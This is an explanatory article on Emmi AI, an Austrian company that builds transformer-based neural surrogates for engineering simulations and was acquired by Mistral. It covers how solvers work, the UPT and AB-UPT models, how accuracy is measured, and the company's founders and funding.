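# Emmi AI: the Austrian engineering simulation startup acquired by Mistral in 2026

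## Engineering simulation and the neural networks that imitate it

Emmi AI was a company in Linz, Austria, that trained neural networks to imitate slow engineering simulations of airflow, heat, moving particles and deforming material. It said its models were for the energy, automotive, semiconductor and aerospace industries (Emmi AI, 2026). Mistral, a Paris company known mainly for its large language models, announced in May 2026 that it had signed an agreement to acquire Emmi AI (Mistral, 2026).

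Manufacturers simulate products because the alternative is to build and test each version. *CarCrashNet* (Elrefaie, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites Toyota's 2010 figures of more than 1,600 crash tests a year, each costing about $30,000 and taking 11 working days to plan and carry out. A crash test also destroys the prototype, so carmakers reserve it for a small number of designs and compare the thousands of earlier variants on computers. Once a car exists, a wind tunnel can quickly test how many different wheel options or ride heights affect airflow, whereas every change of shape needs a new simulation. But the simulation doesn't need a physical car, and it gives the pressure and speed of the air everywhere, not just where there are sensors.

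### How a solver works

A solver is conventional software that computes a physical process step by step from its equations. For air these are the Navier–Stokes equations, under which no air appears or vanishes, and pressure and friction speed up or slow down each parcel of air. Nobody can solve them by hand for a shape as complicated as a car, so engineers divide the space around the car into a mesh of small cells. The solver stores a few numbers for each cell, chiefly pressure and velocity. It uses the numbers in a cell and its neighbours to compute that cell's values a fraction of a second later, then repeats this from the new values. When applied to gases and liquids, this method is called computational fluid dynamics, or CFD.

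Ashton, Fliessbach and colleagues (2024) show in *DrivAerML* how much computing that takes. They simulated 500 variants of the DrivAer, a generic saloon car that aerodynamics researchers use as a shared test case, in air moving at about 140 km/h. Each mesh had roughly 160 million cells. To get a steady average, they needed to simulate about three seconds of airflow, in some 15,000 steps of a fifth of a millisecond each. A typical run took around 40 hours on 1,536 processor cores, equivalent to about seven years on a single core.

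Even a run of that size does not solve the equations in full. The smallest eddies near the bodywork are far smaller than any practical cell, so the solver approximates their effect with a formula called a turbulence model. Methods that model all the turbulence take less computation and finish within hours, but they become unreliable where the flow separates from the surface, as it may at a rear window. Ashton and colleagues used a hybrid method that computes the larger eddies in those regions and models the rest.

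Engineers simulate crashes with finite element analysis, which divides the solid parts themselves into small elements. At each step, the solver calculates how strongly the bent metal resists and which parts are pressing on each other. It uses those forces and the mass at each point to calculate the acceleration, then the next position. Elrefaie and colleagues simulated a Toyota Yaris of 358,457 elements hitting a rigid wall at 56 km/h. At half a microsecond per step, a crash lasting a tenth of a second takes about 200,000 steps, and their run took 97 minutes. With steps half as long, it took 448 minutes. With steps twice as long, it took 48 minutes, but the peak energy absorbed by the structure differed by 27% from the result of Ansys LS-DYNA, the commercial solver they used as a reference, compared with 6% at half a microsecond.

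That Yaris model is coarse. *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* (Nabian, Chavare and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulating a single full-vehicle crash takes more than 15 hours on 16 processors. Mistral says the most detailed models take up to 24 hours on hundreds or thousands of cores.

### From solver results to a neural surrogate

A neural surrogate is a neural network trained on solver results to predict the result for a new design or operating condition. Its makers run the solver on a set of designs, often a few hundred, and store each shape with its result. The network is a long series of multiplications and additions with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a shape as input and computes a value, such as air pressure, at each of many points. A training program compares those values with the solver's and adjusts every weight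 slightly to reduce the difference.

In *AB-UPT*, Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues (2025) trained Emmi AI's main published model design, also called AB-UPT, by going through 400 of the DrivAer simulations 500 times, which makes 200,000 such adjustments. Training took roughly seven hours on one graphics processor. The greater expense was running the DrivAer simulations beforehand, which they estimate cost about $1 million at public cloud prices. A surrogate is therefore worth training only when engineers want many predictions or already have old simulations on disk.

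Once trained, the network answers in seconds, mainly because it skips the solver's time steps. To compute the flow at three seconds, a solver must first compute the 15,000 states before it, updating every cell each time because each cell's next value depends on its neighbours. The network predicts the averaged flow directly from the car's shape in one pass. It can also leave out whatever the engineer doesn't need. Drag depends only on pressure and friction at the car's surface, so *Adapting Automotive Aerodynamics Surrogates to New Vehicle Families via Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a version of AB-UPT that predicts only surface values and leaves out the surrounding air.

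This procedure uses no measurements from real cars. Training moves the network's predictions towards the solver's values, whether or not those values are right. Error is measured against the same values, so one of the comparison tables of Alkin and colleagues lists the solver's error as 0.00. In the Yaris crash, the coarse model on which Elrefaie and colleagues based their training data gave a peak force on the wall of 655 kilonewtons, while published physical tests point to about 550. A surrogate that learned to predict the model's force perfectly would also overstate the real force by about 19%.

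### Tokens and attention

AB-UPT is a transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots. A transformer represents its input as tokens, which are lists of numbers that each stand for one piece of the input. A token in a chatbot stands for a fragment of a word, while one in a car simulation might stand for a point on the bodywork. That token initially encodes little more than the point's position, but by the end of the computation it must contain enough information to determine the pressure there.

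To get that far, the token needs information from elsewhere, because the air at the rear window depends on how the roof affected it. The network brings in this information through an operation called attention. It computes three new lists from each token, called a query, a key and a value. It then multiplies the rear-window token's query with the keys of all the tokens, and a larger product means a stronger connection. The products are converted into shares that add up to 1, and the rear-window token receives the average of all the values, weighted by those shares. Suppose there were only three other tokens, with single numbers as values: 10 for the roof, 5 for a side window and 0 for the front bumper. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the rear window would receive 7 + 1 + 0 = 8. In matrix notation, attention is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the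 length of the lists, and softmax is the function that produces the shares.

The network learns during training that a car's roof affects its rear window, without an engineer programming that rule. Training sets the weights that produce queries and keys, as it does all the other weights. A transformer repeats the attention operation in a dozen or more layers, so one point can influence another through intermediate points.

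The drawback is the number of comparisons. With 16,000 tokens there are 256 million pairs, which one graphics processor can manage, but a token for each of 140 million mesh cells would produce about 20 million billion. Transformers for industrial meshes therefore have to make fewer comparisons, and competing designs differ largely in how they do this. Mistral groups the millions of nodes in a crash mesh into a few thousand tokens, while AB-UPT computes full attention only among a small set of points called anchors.

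### Measuring the error

Surrogates are usually scored by their relative L2 error, which is the size of the prediction error over a whole field divided by the size of the true field. Size here is the square root of the sum of squares. For example, if a field has two points with true values (3, 4) and predicted values (3, 4.5), the errors are 0 and 0.5, so the size of the error is 0.5. The size of the true field is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the relative L2 error is 0.5/5, or 10%. Alkin and colleagues report the average of this error over all test cars, using the solver's values as the true values.

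A low score can hide a large local error. Suppose the true value is 1 at each of a million surface points, and a model predicts it exactly at all but 100, where it predicts 0. The size of the error is √100 = 10 and the size of the field is √1,000,000 = 1,000, so the score is only 1%. This may not matter if the 100 points are scattered, but if they are all at the edge of a mirror where the flow breaks away, the prediction is wrong exactly where an engineer wants to look. Crash data are especially prone to this problem because the back half of a car hardly deforms in a frontal impact. Elrefaie and colleagues warn that such nearly motionless regions can dominate an average.

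They also warn that a relative error depends on what the error is divided by. Their best model for the Yaris has a relative error of 1.5% when they measure where each point of the car ends up, and 9.0% when they measure how far it moved. The predictions are the same in both cases, but positions are large numbers because a car is several metres long, and dividing by them makes the error look small.

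Aerodynamicists often want a single number instead of a field, and the most common is the drag coefficient. The solver or surrogate supplies pressure and friction over the car's surface, and adding up their push against the direction of travel gives the drag force F. The coefficient removes the effects of speed and size:

C_d = 2F / (ρv²A)

where ρ is the density of the air, v its speed and A the car's frontal area. For the baseline DrivAer, with a frontal area of 2.17 square metres, a coefficient of 0.274 at 140 km/h corresponds to a force of about 540 newtons. A change of 0.001 is a "drag count", here about 2 newtons. Ashton and colleagues report that carmakers aim for an accuracy of one or two counts when they compare designs, because every count affects a car's energy use.

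An accurate drag coefficient can also come from an inaccurate flow field. Overestimating the pressure on the nose adds drag, while overestimating it on the tail reduces drag, so the two errors can cancel. Similarly, in the Yaris runs, the longest time step spoiled the energy result but brought the peak wall force closer to the reference than the shorter steps did.

### Three kinds of test

An accuracy figure for a surrogate also depends on which cases its makers tested and what they compared the predictions with.

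The easiest test is to check whether the network agrees with the solver on designs similar to those in its training data. Developers hold back some of their simulations during training and compare the network's predictions with them. Alkin and colleagues drew 50 test cars at random from the DrivAer collection. The network had never processed those exact shapes, but every car in the collection is a variant of one saloon, stretched and bent along 16 dimensions, so each test car closely resembled some of the 400 used in training. This is a fair approximation of how a carmaker would use the network to refine a body style it has already simulated many times.

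It is harder for a model to match the solver on out-of-distribution designs, meaning designs unlike the training cases. The DrivAer collection contains no estate cars or SUVs, no side wind and no rotating wheels. A solver can handle any of these with a new mesh or new settings, because the equations stay the same. Nabian and colleagues rate the flexibility of machine-learning models here as low and expect them to need retraining or extra data. How far a case lies outside the training data matters a good deal. The crash simulations of Elrefaie and colleagues are all frontal, with impact speeds from 50 to 64 km/h and the thickness of selected parts varying by 10% either way. For a model trained on the Yaris runs, a Yaris at 70 km/h would be slightly out of distribution, and a pickup truck struck from the side would be very far out.

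When a surrogate is compared with physical measurements, its error includes the solver's own error. For the baseline DrivAer, the solver gave a drag coefficient of 0.274 and the wind tunnel gave 0.255, a gap of 19 counts. A surrogate within 2 counts of the solver would therefore be 17 to 21 counts from the tunnel. The solver can also get the difference between designs wrong. When Ashton and colleagues added small air deflectors in front of the wheels, drag fell by 7 counts in the solver and 13 in the tunnel, so a designer with a perfect copy of this solver would see about half the benefit. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the set-up, since the simulated car stands on an open road and the real one stood in a tunnel with walls and a collector behind it. Measurements also vary between tunnels, and those of the DrivAer's front lift, the upward force on the front axle, differed by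 48 counts across three of them.

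## What company records and the founders' accounts show

Johannes Brandstetter, Emmi AI's co-founder and chief scientist, was training neural surrogates by early 2020, almost five years before the company existed. In *Building the Frontier Lab for Industrial Engineering*, Brandstetter (2026) writes that this was "a niche pursuit" at the time. Emmi AI grew out of the research group he later set up in Linz.

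### Brandstetter's route to Linz

Brandstetter writes on his website that he began in particle physics. He finished his doctorate in 2018 after several years on CMS, a detector at CERN's particle collider, and co-wrote papers on the Higgs boson. He then spent two and a half years in Linz in the group of Sepp Hochreiter, known for the LSTM, the dominant type of neural network for speech and text processing before transformers. From 2021 to 2023 Brandstetter worked in Amsterdam, first at a university machine-learning lab and then at Microsoft Research, where he turned to large simulations, such as those of weather and climate.

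Emmi AI credits Brandstetter as co-architect of Aurora, a Microsoft weather model, and calls Aurora the world's first AI foundation model for weather forecasting. A foundation model is a large network trained on varied data that users can adapt to many tasks. The claim that Aurora was first is doubtful, because Microsoft published it only in 2024, and Brandstetter's own website lists ClimaX, a paper he co-wrote and presented in October 2023 as "a foundation model for weather and climate". The experience was still relevant to engineering simulation, because conventional weather forecasts also come from solvers.

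In October 2023 he started a group for data-driven simulation at Johannes Kepler University Linz (JKU). He objected to the cost of a new solver run for every change, and to engineers needing different specialised software for each kind of process, even where the processes follow similar patterns. In February 2024 he also became head of simulation research at NXAI, a new company in Linz.

### NXAI and its owners

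Hochreiter founded NXAI in December 2023 with two companies, Netural X and Pierer Digital Holding, according to *AI innovation hub launches in Europe* (Alsop, 2024). Netural X is a "company builder", a firm that sets up startups. Pierer Digital Holding, which belongs to the Austrian businessman Stefan Pierer, supplied NXAI's first funding.

bpv Hügel, the law firm that advised Hochreiter on the deal, gave the shareholdings in The Legal 500, a directory of law firms. Pierer Digital Holding and Netural X each held 37% of NXAI, and Hochreiter held 26%. These shares add up to 100%, so JKU owned no part of NXAI at the time, although the two had a research agreement. The figures date from near NXAI's start, and the shares may have changed with later investment.

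NXAI's main project was a language model. Hochreiter had developed xLSTM, a successor to the LSTM. The computation it needs grows only in proportion to the length of a text, unlike a transformer's. In 2024 NXAI described its simulation work, AI4Simulation, as another central pillar of the company, according to brutkasten's *Hochreiter-Startup NXAI*. It was preparing a paper on particle simulation and a foundation model for simulation.

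NXAI was still trying to raise the money for all this. In spring 2024 it hoped to raise $100 million within the year. By 12 November the target was about €100 million by the beginning of 2025, as NXAI's chairman, Albert Ortig, confirmed in an interview for Invest in Austria's *NXAI* (2024). Ortig called the research of Hochreiter's and Brandstetter's teams the basis of NXAI's future success, and said NXAI was already working on simulation with industrial customers. He mentioned no plan to move that work into a separate company, which was formed 22 days later.

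### The founding declaration

The May 2025 version of Emmi AI's *Imprint*, the notice of basic legal details that companies in Austria must publish on their websites, lists a founding declaration dated 4 December 2024. Emmi AI was an Austrian private limited company (GmbH), and its business was improving product designs and industrial processes with physics-based models and machine learning.

Under Austrian law, a sole founder sets up a GmbH by declaration, whereas several founders sign a contract. The word "declaration" in the notice therefore suggests that one person or company held all the shares on the first day, but the notice doesn't identify the shareholder. It does list the managing directors, who can legally act for the company. In May 2025, Dennis Just was the only one. By January 2026, Emmi AI's *Imprint* also listed Brandstetter and Miks Mikelsons.

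The three men say they all founded the company, but the legal notice does not record this. Nobody seems to dispute their account, and DORDA, the law firm that advised Emmi AI on its financing and its sale, also describes all three as founders. "Co-founder" here refers to someone who started and ran the business, whether or not he owned shares in December 2024.

The notice shows that Emmi AI was based in Linz, because Austrian companies register with the court responsible for their seat and Emmi AI registered with the Regional Court in Linz, under the number FN 643484 a. Its address was also in Linz. French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Buys Vienna's Emmi AI In +€300M Bid* and Tech.eu's funding database entry *Emmi AI* instead place the company in Vienna.

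### Why the simulation group left NXAI

Neither NXAI nor Emmi AI appears to have explained the split in public. Brandstetter comes closest in his 2026 article, where he writes that Just and Mikelsons encouraged him to "go big" and brought business skills that he lacked. This explains why he wanted partners but not why he needed another company, since NXAI already had experienced businesspeople among its owners.

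Money may have been part of the reason for forming a separate company. Investors could back simulation without also paying for a new language model, and NXAI was still looking for €100 million when Emmi AI began. NXAI also narrowed its business afterwards. Its later company profile covers xLSTM, models for industrial data such as time series, and AI that runs on small devices, but not physical simulation. The fundraising and the narrower business would fit either a deliberate division of the work or a departure that NXAI hadn't planned.

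The research began before the company. The list of news under Brandstetter's article dates NeuralDEM, a model of moving particles that Emmi AI later released as its own, to November 2024. NeuralDEM is probably the particle work that NXAI had announced earlier that year.

NXAI kept a stake in the new company. The law firm Oberhammer represented it as a shareholder in Emmi AI's 2025 funding round, according to CEE Legal Matters' *Dorda and Oberhammer Advise on Emmi AI's EUR 15 Million Seed Financing*. DORDA reports that two firms advised NXAI as a seller in 2026, so it presumably still held shares then. The size of the holding is not public. If NXAI's own ownership hadn't changed, each 10% of Emmi AI it held would have given Hochreiter an indirect 2.6% stake, and Netural X and Pierer Digital Holding 3.7% each.

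Oberhammer describes Emmi AI as a spin-out of NXAI's AI4Simulation group. Invest in Austria's *Mistral AI acquires Austrian AI startup Emmi AI* (2026) calls it a spin-off of both JKU and NXAI. Both descriptions fit the research, since Brandstetter led a group at each, but Oberhammer mentions only NXAI of the two as a shareholder.

### Just and Mikelsons

Dennis Just, the chief executive, had spent his career in consumer software rather than engineering. An early profile by Swisspreneur, a Swiss podcast about startups, says he started his first company while still at school and ran a translation service at university, which he closed after two years. The Org's *Dennis Just* lists a degree in economics and engineering from the Technical University of Berlin, followed by posts at Swiss companies. He was head of product at the shopping site DeinDeal and chief operating officer of the finance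 company Numbrs. From 2013 to 2017 he led Knip, a digital insurance broker he had founded.

He then ran Smallpdf, a Zurich company that offers online PDF editing tools, from 2019 to 2023. He did not found the company, although some accounts say he did, including the summary of Swisspreneur's *Building a Landmark European AI Exit in 18 Months* (2026), an interview he gave after the sale of Emmi AI. Smallpdf launched in 2012, and EU-Startups' *In a nutshell* (2020) presents Manuel Stofer as its co-founder and Just as its chief executive. Startupticker.ch's *In the hands of seasoned leaders* also reports that Smallpdf appointed Just to the post, when more than 25 million people a month were using its tools.

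Just has also held a post at 3VC, a Vienna investment firm that became one of Emmi AI's lead investors. The Org lists him as a venture partner there since 2022, and Zonebourse's *Dennis Just* gives a start date of January 2022 and no end date. Such directory entries can be out of date, but both place his start at 3VC before Emmi AI existed.

Much less is public about Miks Mikelsons, the chief operating officer. Emmi AI says he oversaw operations and project delivery and had a background in "building high performance organizations", but it doesn't name any, so his earlier career can't be checked the way Brandstetter's and Just's can. *Mistral AI acquires Latvian-co-founded physics AI platform Emmi AI* (2026), from Latvia's investment agency, LIAA, adds that he is Latvian.

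### The €15 million seed round

On 25 April 2025, less than five months after its founding, Emmi AI announced a €15 million seed round, usually a startup's first substantial investment from professional funds. The company planned to use the money to hire more engineers and researchers, develop its simulation platform further and expand into more industries, according to Tech.eu's *Austria's Emmi AI raises €15M to bring real-time AI simulations*.

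3VC, Speedinvest, Serena and PUSH led the round. French Tech Journal names Serena, a Paris fund, as the sole leader and the other three as participants. CEE Legal Matters lists all four as leaders, joined by other funds it does not name, and is the better source on this point because its account draws on the firms that did the legal work. Emmi AI's valuation in the round is not public, so there is no way to calculate what stake the funds received for their €15 million.

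Investors' confidence in a young company can be evidence that its technology works, since they have usually examined it and are risking money. That evidence is somewhat weaker for 3VC, because Just, Emmi AI's chief executive, also had a role there. Tech.eu doesn't mention that role when it quotes Peter Lasinger, a general partner at 3VC, praising Emmi AI for tackling "previously unsolvable engineering challenges". The directories show no such link between Just and the other three lead investors, but their investments reflect a judgement about the company's prospects, and none of them has published tests of its models.

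Emmi AI calls the round the largest seed investment ever in an Austrian startup, and Tech.eu and Invest in Austria repeat this. DORDA, which was Emmi AI's law firm, calls it "by far the largest" in the history of Austrian venture capital but gives neither a ranking nor the size of the previous record. French Tech Journal says only that it was Austria's largest seed round of the year. The all-time claim may well be true, but "seed" has no legal definition. Companies and their investors decide what to call a round, so any such record depends partly on how other startups labelled theirs.

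### Whether Emmi AI was already profitable

One chapter of Just's 2026 interview with Swisspreneur is titled "Why They Raised €15M After Becoming Profitable". If Emmi AI was profitable before April 2025, it needed the investment to grow faster rather than to survive. According to the podcast's summary, the money let the team keep investing in the technology without basing every decision on its "runway", the time before a company runs out of cash.

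No published accounts or revenue figures are available to test this claim. It comes from a chapter title, and the accompanying summary is wrong about who founded Smallpdf, so the claim's wording may also be inaccurate.

Only 142 days passed between the founding declaration and the announcement of the round, and Emmi AI says it won its first contracts with large companies in early 2025. Any profit before the round must therefore cover a few months at most. That is quite possible for a small company. If it had ten employees who cost €100,000 a month in total, and one customer paid €500,000 for a project, it would be profitable over its first four months. Such a profit would show that a customer was willing to pay for the work, but it would be weak evidence that the company could support a team three times as large.

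The company's costs may also have been unusually low. Brandstetter kept his professorship at JKU, and NXAI had paid for some of the earlier research. If Emmi AI could build on models that others had funded, it would have needed to spend less in its first months than a company starting from nothing. Its agreement with NXAI is not public, so it is unclear how much, if anything, Emmi AI paid to use the earlier work.

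Emmi AI was in no immediate danger of running out of money after the round. If 30 employees had each cost €150,000 a year, including computing, €15 million would have lasted more than three years without any income. The company agreed to its sale 13 months after the round.

### A small, scattered team

Emmi AI had about 30 to 35 employees by the time of the sale. The company gives 30 on one page and more than 30 on another, while Invest in Austria gives about 35. Rounding or recent hires could explain the differences. All these numbers seem to come from the company, but they are easier to believe than its claims about performance, because Mistral was about to take on the whole team.

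According to an Emmi AI fact sheet, the team included eleven nationalities and worked in eight locations, so at least seven people, and probably many more, worked outside Linz. According to the sale announcement carried by LIAA, the team was based in Austria, Germany and Lithuania. Invest in Austria reports that the company's researchers and engineers came from universities including JKU, Oxford and Harvard.

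Just says the team had no traditional sales operation. According to the Swisspreneur summary, it published strong technical work and large industrial companies then approached it. This is plausible because its customers employ simulation engineers who can read and judge such papers. But it can't fully explain the early contracts. Emmi AI released AB-UPT in June 2025, after signing its first large customers. NeuralDEM and papers from Brandstetter's years as an academic had come out before those customers signed.

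Some early customers may instead have come through NXAI, which already had industrial clients for its simulation work in November 2024. Emmi AI doesn't say whether any of those clients followed Brandstetter to the new company. It also doesn't name the "Fortune 500 engineering teams" that it says used its models.

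## How Emmi AI's models work

The design that Emmi AI developed into AB-UPT dates from February 2024, ten months before the company existed. At the time, researchers mostly used one kind of network for simulations on a mesh and another for those that track moving particles, even where the physics was similar. Alkin, Fürst and colleagues (2024) proposed a single design for both in *Universal Physics Transformers*. Benedikt Alkin and Johannes Brandstetter were then at JKU and NXAI, and both later co-wrote the AB-UPT paper at Emmi AI.

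### The Universal Physics Transformer

One test in the 2024 paper simulated a fluid flowing through a flat pipe past one to four round obstacles. A solver computed each case on a mesh of 29,000 to 59,000 points, and the Universal Physics Transformer, or UPT, had to predict how the flow would develop over 100 seconds. UPT reads each mesh as a point cloud, a list of positions with the flow values at each, and ignores the connections between points. A small network turns each entry into a token, so a mesh of 40,000 points becomes 40,000 tokens.

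Attention among 40,000 tokens would take 1.6 billion comparisons in every layer, so UPT first reduces the number of tokens. It picks 2,048 of the points at random as "supernodes", and each supernode gathers information from all the points within a set distance. Random selection tends to place more supernodes where the mesh is finest, which is where the flow is complicated, for instance just behind an obstacle.

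The supernodes then exchange information in a transformer, which takes about 4.2 million comparisons per layer. Next, UPT compresses them further into 512 tokens, using 512 queries learned during training, each of which collects a weighted average from the supernodes. The tokens no longer belong to particular points of the mesh. Together they form a compressed state of the whole pipe, which is the same size for a mesh of 29,000 points as for one of 59,000.

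A second transformer takes the current compressed state and computes the state one second later. Repeating this step covers the full 100 seconds. The solver needed between 2,000 and 200,000 steps for the same period, because its calculation becomes unstable if the steps are too long.

The last part of UPT, the decoder, turns the compressed state into physical values. Its input is a query point, which can be any position in the pipe, on or off the mesh. The decoder converts the position into a query, compares it with the keys of the 512 tokens, and computes the flow at that position from the average of their values. Query points don't affect one another, so the prediction at one point is the same however many others the decoder computes.

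A network that predicts step by step normally has to decode the whole flow after each step and encode it again for the next. UPT can skip this and predict each compressed state directly from the last. To make this possible, the researchers also trained it so that decoding a newly encoded state reproduced the input, and encoding a decoded prediction reproduced the compressed state it came from. Training required more computation and accuracy stayed about the same, but the time for a full run on one graphics processor fell from 2 seconds to 0.3 seconds.

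The solver took 120 seconds for that run on 16 ordinary processors. The paper lists UPT as 400 times faster, but that is partly because UPT ran on different hardware. On the same 16 processors, UPT took 3 seconds, so the method itself was about 40 times faster.

UPT treats particles as another point cloud. It learns the velocity field that the particles move in and can compute the velocity at any position, but it doesn't track individual particles. NeuralDEM, the particle model that Emmi AI later released, extended UPT with several branches for different physical quantities. AB-UPT, a later model, also uses several branches.

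### Two designs in successive versions of one paper

The paper that introduced AB-UPT originally had a different title and described a different model. Its first version, *NeuralCFD* (Bleeker, Dorfer and colleagues, February 2025), presented the Geometry-preserving Universal Physics Transformer, or GP-UPT. It started from the observation that 27 design parameters can specify a wide range of ordinary cars, while the flow around one of them can fill a mesh of more than a hundred million cells. A network should therefore be able to represent the shape with relatively few tokens and devote its computation to the output.

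GP-UPT predicted an averaged flow, so it dropped the transformer that moves the state forward in time but kept the supernodes and the query points. Its main addition was in the encoder, where each block of layers took in the original supernodes again so that later blocks still had direct access to the car's shape.

A June 2025 revision replaced GP-UPT with AB-UPT. JKU's research database lists Alkin and colleagues' work under both titles, with the original date, 13 February 2025. Mistral's *Physics AI research that’s shaping the industry* (2026) dates AB-UPT to 23 February 2025, which fits GP-UPT better. According to ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine-learning papers, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the work in 2025 under the AB-UPT title.

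Emmi AI also uses the old name for a product, *NeuralCFD*, which its product page says runs on AB-UPT. An early 2025 result for "NeuralCFD" may therefore come from a different network than the one Emmi AI later sold. For example, one of GP-UPT's main results was that training first on simulations that took little compute reduced the number of compute-intensive ones it needed by more than half. The AB-UPT version of the paper doesn't repeat that experiment.

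Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues explain the new design with a series of trials on the Ahmed body, a simplified car shape, using meshes of about 20 million cells. They began with UPT, which had only one attention layer in its decoder and did nearly all of its computation before receiving the query position. Its error for vorticity, the local spin of the air, was 37%. Enlarging the decoder reduced this to 15%.

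They then removed the encoder and treated every point of interest as a token in a plain transformer, so each point went through all the layers. The error fell to about 7%, but predicting the full mesh took 163 seconds instead of 1.4, and each point's prediction depended on which other points were included. AB-UPT keeps most of the plain transformer but restores UPT's speed and again predicts each query point independently of the others.

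### One car through AB-UPT

The solver mesh for one DrivAer saloon has about 8.8 million points on the car's surface and 140 million in the surrounding air. AB-UPT has three branches, one for the car's geometry, one for the physics on its surface and one for the physics in the air (the "volume").

The geometry branch starts with about 64,000 points from the car's outer shape and picks 16,384 of them as supernodes. Each supernode gathers information from nearby points, as in UPT, but the network now uses the positions of those points relative to the supernode. A rounded edge therefore produces the same local pattern on the bonnet as on the boot. The network then adds each supernode's absolute position, and one transformer layer lets the supernodes exchange information across the whole car. Doubling the number of input points did not change the test error, so 64,000 seem to capture as much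 of the shape as the model can use.

The other two branches start from anchors, which are 16,384 points on the car's surface and another 16,384 in the air around it. Each anchor begins as a token of 192 numbers that encodes only its position and whether it is on the surface or in the air. All the anchors then pass through 12 layers.

In the first layer, the anchors get information about the shape through cross-attention. The anchors supply the queries, and the geometry tokens supply the keys and values, so an anchor on the rear window can receive information about the slope of the roof. The researchers also tried supplying the geometry in the middle of the network or at the end, and both gave worse results.

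The next four layers alternate between attention within the surface and volume branches and attention between them. Within a branch, anchors attend only to anchors in that branch. Between branches, surface anchors attend to volume anchors and vice versa. This lets the predicted pressure on the rear window depend on how the air separates behind it, and the predicted airflow depend on conditions at the window. Both branches use the same weights in these layers.

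The last seven layers have separate weights for surface and volume tokens, and no further information passes between the two groups. A final multiplication converts each surface token into four numbers, one for pressure and three for friction in each direction. Each volume token becomes seven numbers, one for pressure, three for velocity and three for vorticity.

The researchers made the split because air touching the bodywork has zero velocity, so solvers calculate surface values under a different condition from values in the open air. Splitting also roughly halves the number of attention comparisons per layer, from about 1.07 billion among all 32,768 anchors to about 540 million within two sets of 16,384. In the trials on the Ahmed body, the split cut the time for 100 training steps from 16 seconds to 11, but it made the surface predictions worse until the researchers added the exchange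 between branches and the separate final layers.

The DrivAer simulations all use the same wind speed, so this version of AB-UPT has no input for it. *AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications* (2025) applies the design to aircraft at different speeds and angles to the airflow. In UPT, a small network already converted such settings into numbers that scale and shift the tokens in every layer. *SMART* (2026), a study by outside researchers, uses the same method to give AB-UPT additional simulation parameters.

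### Anchors and query points

At this stage the network has predictions for 32,768 positions, but an engineer may want them for all 149 million. AB-UPT treats the remaining positions as query points. These pass through the same 12 layers as the anchors, with the same weights, but only anchors supply keys and values, so query points receive information from the anchors without influencing them.

In the earlier example of attention, a point on the rear window received 8 from three other tokens. Suppose those three are anchors, and the engineer also requests a prediction for a door handle. In full attention, the door handle would become a fourth token with its own key and value. If its value were 18 and it took a share of 0.2, the three anchors would split the remaining 0.8, and the window would receive 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 18 = 10. An unrelated request would therefore change the prediction for the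 window. In AB-UPT, the door handle has no key or value, so the window still receives 8.

Because of this independence, the network can process query points in batches and join the results. A graphics processor only has to hold the anchors and one batch at a time, so its memory use does not grow with the mesh. With batches of a million points, the DrivAer mesh would take about 149 rounds. The anchors' keys and values are the same in each round, so the network can store them after the first and reuse them.

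Engineers can also leave out points they don't need. For example, a drag calculation needs the 8.8 million surface points, about a seventeenth of the total, but none of the query points in the air. It still needs the volume anchors because the surface branch uses information from them.

The model does more than average nearby values when it makes a prediction at a query point. Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues compared its predictions with those of a simpler method, which ran only the anchors through the network and then interpolated between the three nearest. On the Ahmed body, the simpler method's mean squared error was about ten times as large for velocity and 14 times as large for vorticity.

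The network doesn't need query points during training. In each training step, the researchers drew new anchors at random from the solver's mesh and compared only the predictions at those anchors with the solver's values. After 500 passes through the data, the network had used about 8.2 million volume points from each car, at most 6% of the cells in the air. When the researchers later added query points, the loss at those points was only 0.37% higher than at the anchors. Training with query points as well removed most of that gap, but each step took about 70% longer.

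The predictions depend on which anchors are chosen. Another random draw gives slightly different keys and values, and so a slightly different pressure at the same position on the rear window. When comparing the model with others, the researchers averaged the scores over ten evaluation runs, partly to reduce this variation.

AB-UPT has no fixed output resolution, since a query point can be anywhere. An engineer could request a value for every tenth of a millimetre along the edge of a mirror. The network would return those values, but they may not contain real detail at that scale, because it computes them all from the same 32,768 anchors and from weights it learned on solver meshes of finite resolution.

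### The saving from anchors

The cost of attention follows from counting comparisons. Let N be the total number of points and M the number of anchors among them. In full attention, every point's query meets every point's key, which makes N² comparisons in each layer. With anchors, the M anchors compare themselves with one another, and each of the remaining N − M points compares itself with the M anchors. The total is

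M² + (N − M)M = NM

If the N query points are all additional to the anchors, the total is M² + NM. The M² term hardly matters when M is much smaller than N. For 140 million points and a round 16,000 anchors, M² is 256 million and NM is 2.24 trillion, so M² is about 0.01% of NM.

The saving over full attention is therefore

N² / NM = N / M = 140,000,000 / 16,000 = 8,750

Each of the 149 million points in and around the DrivAer car attends to 16,384 keys per layer, whichever branch the keys come from. Full attention among all the points would require about 9,100 times as many comparisons.

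The time saved is smaller than the reduction in comparisons, because a transformer also processes every token separately after each attention step, and that work grows in proportion to N with or without anchors. On the Ahmed body, adding anchor attention to the plain transformer cut the time for a full prediction from 163 seconds to 2.6 seconds, making it about 63 times faster.

Other designs avoid full attention too. Transolver sorts the points into a few hundred groups and computes attention only among the groups, so its computation also grows in proportion to N. But it has no independent query points, so it has to process all of its points together. Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues estimate that its successor, Transolver++, would need about 256 graphics processors for a mesh of 140 million cells. They extrapolated from a published run with 2.5 million cells on four processors. AB-UPT can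 handle the larger mesh on one processor if it processes the query points in batches.

Anchors also require computation, which matters most in training. Without query points, only the M² term remains, so doubling the number of anchors quadruples the number of comparisons. Going from 16,384 anchors per branch to 131,072 would multiply the comparisons by 64. The researchers list this as a limitation and suggest that a model with very many anchors would need a form of attention that requires less computation.

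Counting comparisons shows how much computation an extra anchor adds, but finding out how many anchors a particular flow needs takes experiments. When the researchers varied the number for the DrivAer, going from about 4,000 to 8,000 anchors reduced the test loss by 8%, while going from 32,000 to 64,000 reduced it by only 2%. At 131,000, the model began to fit the training cars better and the test cars worse. These results come from training on 400 similar cars, and a more varied collection or a more complicated flow might need more anchors.

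### Predicting from the shape alone

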